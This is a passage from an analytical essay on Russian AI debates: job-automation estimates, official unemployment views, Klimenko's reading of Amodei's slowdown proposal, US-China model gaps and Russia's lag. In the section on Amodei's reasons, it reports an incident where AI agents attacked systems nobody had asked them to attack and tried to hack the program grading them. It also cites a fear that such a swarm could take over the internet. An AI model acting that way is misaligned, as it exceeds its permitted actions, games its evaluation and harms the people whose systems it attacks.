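If all 75 lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise from 2.2% to about 9.5%. Nobody expects that, and the institute gave no date beyond "soon". Klimenko says AI's victims are appearing too fast to count, but the institute had counted the likely ones and declined to give the number because it did not want to cause panic.

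### Kapeliushnikov's upper limit

The labour economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov gives a far calmer estimate in a working paper that scores Russian occupations for automation risk. He took the scores from a 2025 study for the International Labour Organization. Its researchers broke occupations into tasks and asked over 1,600 workers, and then experts, how far AI could do each task. They reconciled the answers with the help of two AI models and averaged them into a score for each occupation, from 0 (only a person can do the job) to 1 (AI can do all of it). Kapeliushnikov applied these scores to the 2019 labour force survey by Rosstat, the state statistics agency, because it has since stopped giving independent researchers such detailed data on occupations.

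The average Russian job has an AI exposure score of 0.30. About 31% of jobs face at least significant exposure, including about 12% that face high exposure, while 49% face effectively no risk. Less than 1% could be open to full automation. Clerks are the most exposed, with an average score of 0.53, but they made up only about 3% of the workforce. Kapeliushnikov concludes that AI will mostly rearrange tasks within jobs, and calls fears of extremely high unemployment "unfounded alarmism".

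The old data do little harm. He calculates that changes in the mix of occupations had raised the average to 0.34 by 2025. (Applying his own averages for the nine broad groups to the 2025 mix gives a rise of only about 0.01, so even 0.34 may be too high.)

Kapeliushnikov and the institute agree that clerks are most at risk, but they differ widely on manual work. The institute gives skilled manual workers at AI-using firms a 48% risk of replacement, while Kapeliushnikov finds that none of them face high exposure. The scores he used concern generative AI, which writes text and code, whereas the institute may also have counted robots and machine vision. Even so, 48% looks very high for welders and electricians, and only Kapeliushnikov's method is open to inspection.

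Kapeliushnikov treats his results as an upper limit because they describe what would happen if every employer adopted AI at once. But the limit applies only to the AI of about 2025. He admits that further progress could make the consequences much more dramatic, and says science cannot measure this. His reassurance, like Klimenko's hope, therefore depends on AI not getting much better. AI has already become much better since the original study, and a new round of scoring would probably put more jobs in the exposed groups.

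### Why officials expect no lasting rise

Labour minister Anton Kotyakov told Vedomosti in June that there would be no "global changes" in the unemployment rate. Later that month Alexander Isakov, head of macroeconomic research at Sberbank, said that demand for particular skills may fall but that Russia as a whole will see no large, long-term rise in unemployment. According to the news agency Prime, he reasons that automation raises productivity and profits, which gives the government money to support the economy, and that workers then need to move into growing industries for real wages to rise. In November Eleonora Kavshar, who chairs the Duma's labour committee, called predictions of millions of unemployed mere hypotheses, according to Kommersant's *Госдума оценила риски увольнений* (2026).

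All three have reasons to sound calm. A minister and a senior deputy do not want to frighten voters, and Sberbank sells AI. But the unemployment rate supports their view so far. It was 2.2% in March 2026, just above the record low of 2.1% from August 2025, and Kavshar gave about the same figure in November.

Isakov and Klimenko could both be right if unemployment rose for several years and then fell. Isakov is talking about the long run, while Klimenko worries that people will lose jobs before new ones appear. Isakov's argument depends on the government using the gains to support the economy, at a time when it is spending heavily on the war.

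The low unemployment rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. The war and a shrinking working-age population have left Russia short of workers, which would hide a good deal of displacement. Russian employers have traditionally cut pay and hours in bad times rather than dismiss people. Vyzhutovich writes that companies now hope to expand without hiring many new staff. When a firm never advertises a post, there is no dismissal to count, and the IT graduate who might have filled it but takes a worse-paid job elsewhere still counts as employed.

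## How does he compare Russia's AI with that of the United States and China?

Klimenko has said more about the contest between the United States and China than about Russia's place behind them. His main comment was on a call to slow the development of the most powerful AI models, which Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, made on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed it. Three days later Klimenko told Govorit Moskva that the call was "a fight with China" and was meant to limit the Chinese because they build more cheaply and faster. He said companies that value themselves in the trillions don't want that competition, and that the call reminded him a little of the nuclear states proposing to ban everyone else from having the bomb.

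Klimenko cited Musk as a precedent, saying that he had called AI a manifestation of Satan and demanded that people slow it down, then suddenly launched the chatbot Grok and changed his mind. The order of events is about right. Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. News that he had founded an AI company came out that April, and Grok followed in November. Musk had registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared, which supports Klimenko's suspicion more strongly than the events Klimenko cited.

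But Musk kept warning about AI after he started selling it, so "changed his mind" is not quite right. The precedent also has little to do with China, because Musk was far behind OpenAI in 2023 and a pause would have helped him catch up with an American rival.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down, and neither is about China. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, because it now helps build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

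His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access an employee has. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what the others decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

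According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He also asks Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported the Chinese reaction on 14 September, the day before Klimenko spoke. Klimenko's reading of the plan is close to Beijing's, whether or not he took it from there.

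Klimenko is right that limiting China is part of the plan, but Anthropic says so openly. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* urges America and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, noted with some irritation that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

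Klimenko's explanation leaves out that Amodei wants American companies to slow down as well. Somebody who only wanted to hold China back would ask for the chip ban and carry on at full speed. The proposed American slowdown is why Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, could attack the same plan for helping China. American companies were also divided. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay came out, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Huang had a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips.

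### Would a commercial motive matter?

There are good grounds for suspecting self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A company in first place has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the ranking. Amodei promises that companies could slow down together without "sacrificing commercial advantage".

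A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Outsiders can check some of Amodei's case. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident. It also examined Anthropic's internal data, and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That supports Amodei's first reason, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

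People with less to gain were worried as well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) mentions a petition to the American government from more than 1,000 AI workers, though many of them presumably own shares in AI companies. It also mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and the industry over his worries a few days before the essay appeared.

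The motive matters more to the question of who should write the rules. If Anthropic and its competitors set the limits, they can choose ones that hurt newcomers and don't affect their own plans. Karpf accepts that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, which is a better use of the suspicion than Klimenko's. Klimenko seems to treat the motive as enough reason to dismiss the danger, probably because he already finds the danger far-fetched and thinks nuclear war is more likely. If the danger isn't real, money and China are the obvious remaining explanations.

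### The nuclear club

The comparison with nuclear weapons is fair about the inequality between states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers and bars the other members from having nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to help with civilian nuclear power and to hold talks on disarmament. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, so it was one of the states saying "let's forbid others".

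That history gives little support to Klimenko's argument. The five had selfish reasons for the rule, but it was probably still a good one. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and only nine have it today.

The comparison is also off about who is outside the club. China already builds models close to the best ones, so a deal would look more like the Soviet-American arms talks of the 1970s, when both sides had the weapons. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign anything that keeps it in second place permanently, and that Washington should threaten to throttle China's progress to get limits that bind both countries. Salib thus accepts much of Klimenko's objection and treats it as a condition a deal must meet. Russia belongs to the nuclear club but not the AI one, and Klimenko didn't say which side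 of the ban he expects it to be on.

### Are Chinese models cheaper and faster?

Chinese models were plainly cheaper when they first alarmed the American industry. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) generated by its R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, or parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the models without paying the developer. It is hard for companies that sell access to their models to compete with that.

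That 27-fold difference may not still hold in late 2026, because American companies have since released cheap models of their own. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee that a finished job will cost less, since a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts. Klimenko's claim is plausible as a general tendency, but he gave no prices to check.

The claim that China is moving faster than the United States is harder to defend. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The research group Epoch AI put the gap for such models at six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The leading American laboratories also have stronger models that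 they have not released. If China stays three months behind, it is moving at the same speed as the United States, and it is faster only if the gap is shrinking. Even keeping pace is impressive, since Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing capacity.

The three-month figure also gives Klimenko's view some support, though he didn't make this argument himself. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety work "even an extra year or two". If American companies can slow down only by the size of their lead, three months is not enough. The rest of the time has to come from an agreement with China or from slowing China down, so the plan depends heavily on the chip controls.

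### A Chinese network and a Russian one

Klimenko's other remark about national differences is more relevant to what Russia should build. He told Ananyeva on 15 September that a network has only the morals of its trainers, so the Chinese get a Chinese network and "we" get a Russian one. He said this applies to everything from simple knowledge, such as who won the Great Patriotic War (the Soviet war against Nazi Germany), to moral guidelines. He called this "already proven" but named no study.

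It can happen at several points. Developers first train a network on an enormous collection of text, from which it learns facts and the usual way of describing them. Then people write example answers and rate the network's replies, which trains it in what to say and what to refuse. The company that runs the service can also add a filter. Chinese, American and Russian developers may make different choices at each stage.

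Research broadly supports him. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) measured how favourably models described thousands of political figures. Western and Chinese models differed in whom they praised. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models, including Russian ones, in the six official languages of the United Nations. It found refusals and omissions everywhere, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience.

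But a model's country of origin explains only part of the variation. Buyl and colleagues also found differences among Western models, and the same model could rate people differently in English and in Chinese. Training text also comes from other countries. In January 2025 Yandex suspected that its data had leaked into the training of DeepSeek, according to a Govorit Moskva headline. Klimenko's example is also odd, because any decent model can correctly name who won the war. Models are more likely to differ in how much credit they give the Soviet Union, or in their answers about the war in Ukraine.

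If Klimenko is right, Russia has a reason to train its own models, and the new AI law's preference for them makes sense. But the law also allows a "national" model to be built on DeepSeek or Qwen, and by his reasoning such a model would start out with Chinese values. Retraining can change those values. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided. Retraining costs far less than building a model from scratch, but developers can only correct the biases they think to look for.

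Users may also care less about a network's nationality than Klimenko does. DeepSeek became the top free app in Russia's App Store in January 2025. A Russian network with Russian values will have little influence if people prefer a better foreign one, and that depends on how far behind Russian developers are.

### How far behind is Russia?

Klimenko does not appear to have quantified Russia's lag or explained its causes. The best-known estimate comes from German Gref of Sberbank. He told his bank's technology conference in September that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones "by all estimates" and that he feared the lag would persist, Computerra reported on 24 September. Gref blamed a shortage of computing capacity, saying that the winners are now those who can run many experiments at the same time.

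Adding Gref's six months to Raschka's three would put Russia roughly nine months behind the best American models on sale. But Gref didn't name the estimates or the tests behind them, and he runs a company that makes one of the models in question. A headline in Argumenty Nedeli in July gave a much larger gap, putting the United States and China five years ahead of the rest of the world. That can't be right about the models themselves, because Russian chatbots are far better than anything on sale five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. It may be closer to the truth for chips and data centres, which, unlike some models, can't be downloaded.

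Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, also blames computing capacity. On 29 September, Business FM reported that he had warned that unequal access to it would make Russia fall behind. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, so Russian developers already face the kind of ban that Amodei wants to tighten on China. Yandex's strongest listed supercomputer, Chervonenkis, had 1,592 top-end Nvidia chips when it entered the world ranking in 2021. Musk's company opened a data centre with 100,000 newer ones in 2024. Yandex has probably added chips since. In October, CNews reported that the company was moving its supercomputers to new sites after drone attacks, though it said the machines were unharmed.

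Developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better design. In September Yandex presented an experimental model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, which CNews described as "sovereign" and good at answering questions in Russian. It is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters, in this case 80 billion, for each piece of text. This takes less computing than using all of them.

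Vladimir Rubtsov, a junior researcher at the Russian organisation Kolaboratoria, thinks the gap will grow. He told Govorit Moskva on 24 September that more computing capacity allows more experiments, which produce a stronger model. That model then writes code, reads the scientific literature, generates data and automates the next experiments. Companies with better and cheaper AI cut their costs first, so a technical lead becomes an economic one, while Russian developers come to depend on foreign platforms.

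This is the same process that worries Amodei, seen from a country that is behind. China is a partial counterexample, because it has stayed close to the United States with less computing capacity, helped by methods that others publish. But the process may have become strong only this year, and the gap in capability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. If the best models now improve twice as fast, a six-month lag puts Russia as far behind as a one-year lag did before.

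Olga Uskova, the founder of the Russian AI company Cognitive Technologies, gave a different explanation to Теляшев (2026), in *Глава Cognitive Technologies*. She said Russia lags badly because it relied for years on ready-made foreign systems and lost the habit of using its own, and she called for a programme of large-scale adoption. The outlet's subheading says Russia is not behind in developing AI, but Uskova isn't quoted as saying so, and Sber and Yandex have both admitted that it is. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, similarly argued at Gref's conference that how people use a model matters much more than making it bigger. All of these speakers have interests at stake, since Gref and Krainov need chips, Uskova needs customers, and Oreshkin speaks for a government that can't easily buy the chips.

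Klimenko's praise of Chinese speed and prices is consistent with Gref's ranking of China ahead of Russia. His belief in national networks matches Rubtsov's worry about dependence, but it also makes the shortage of chips more serious, because a country that wants its own values in a model has to be able to train one. He hasn't said whether Russian firms should use cheap Chinese models in the meantime, as Uskova's emphasis on adoption might suggest. He also hasn't considered that a slower AI race could benefit Russia. Limits on the most powerful models would have little effect on Russian developers, who don't have such models yet, and would give them time to catch up.
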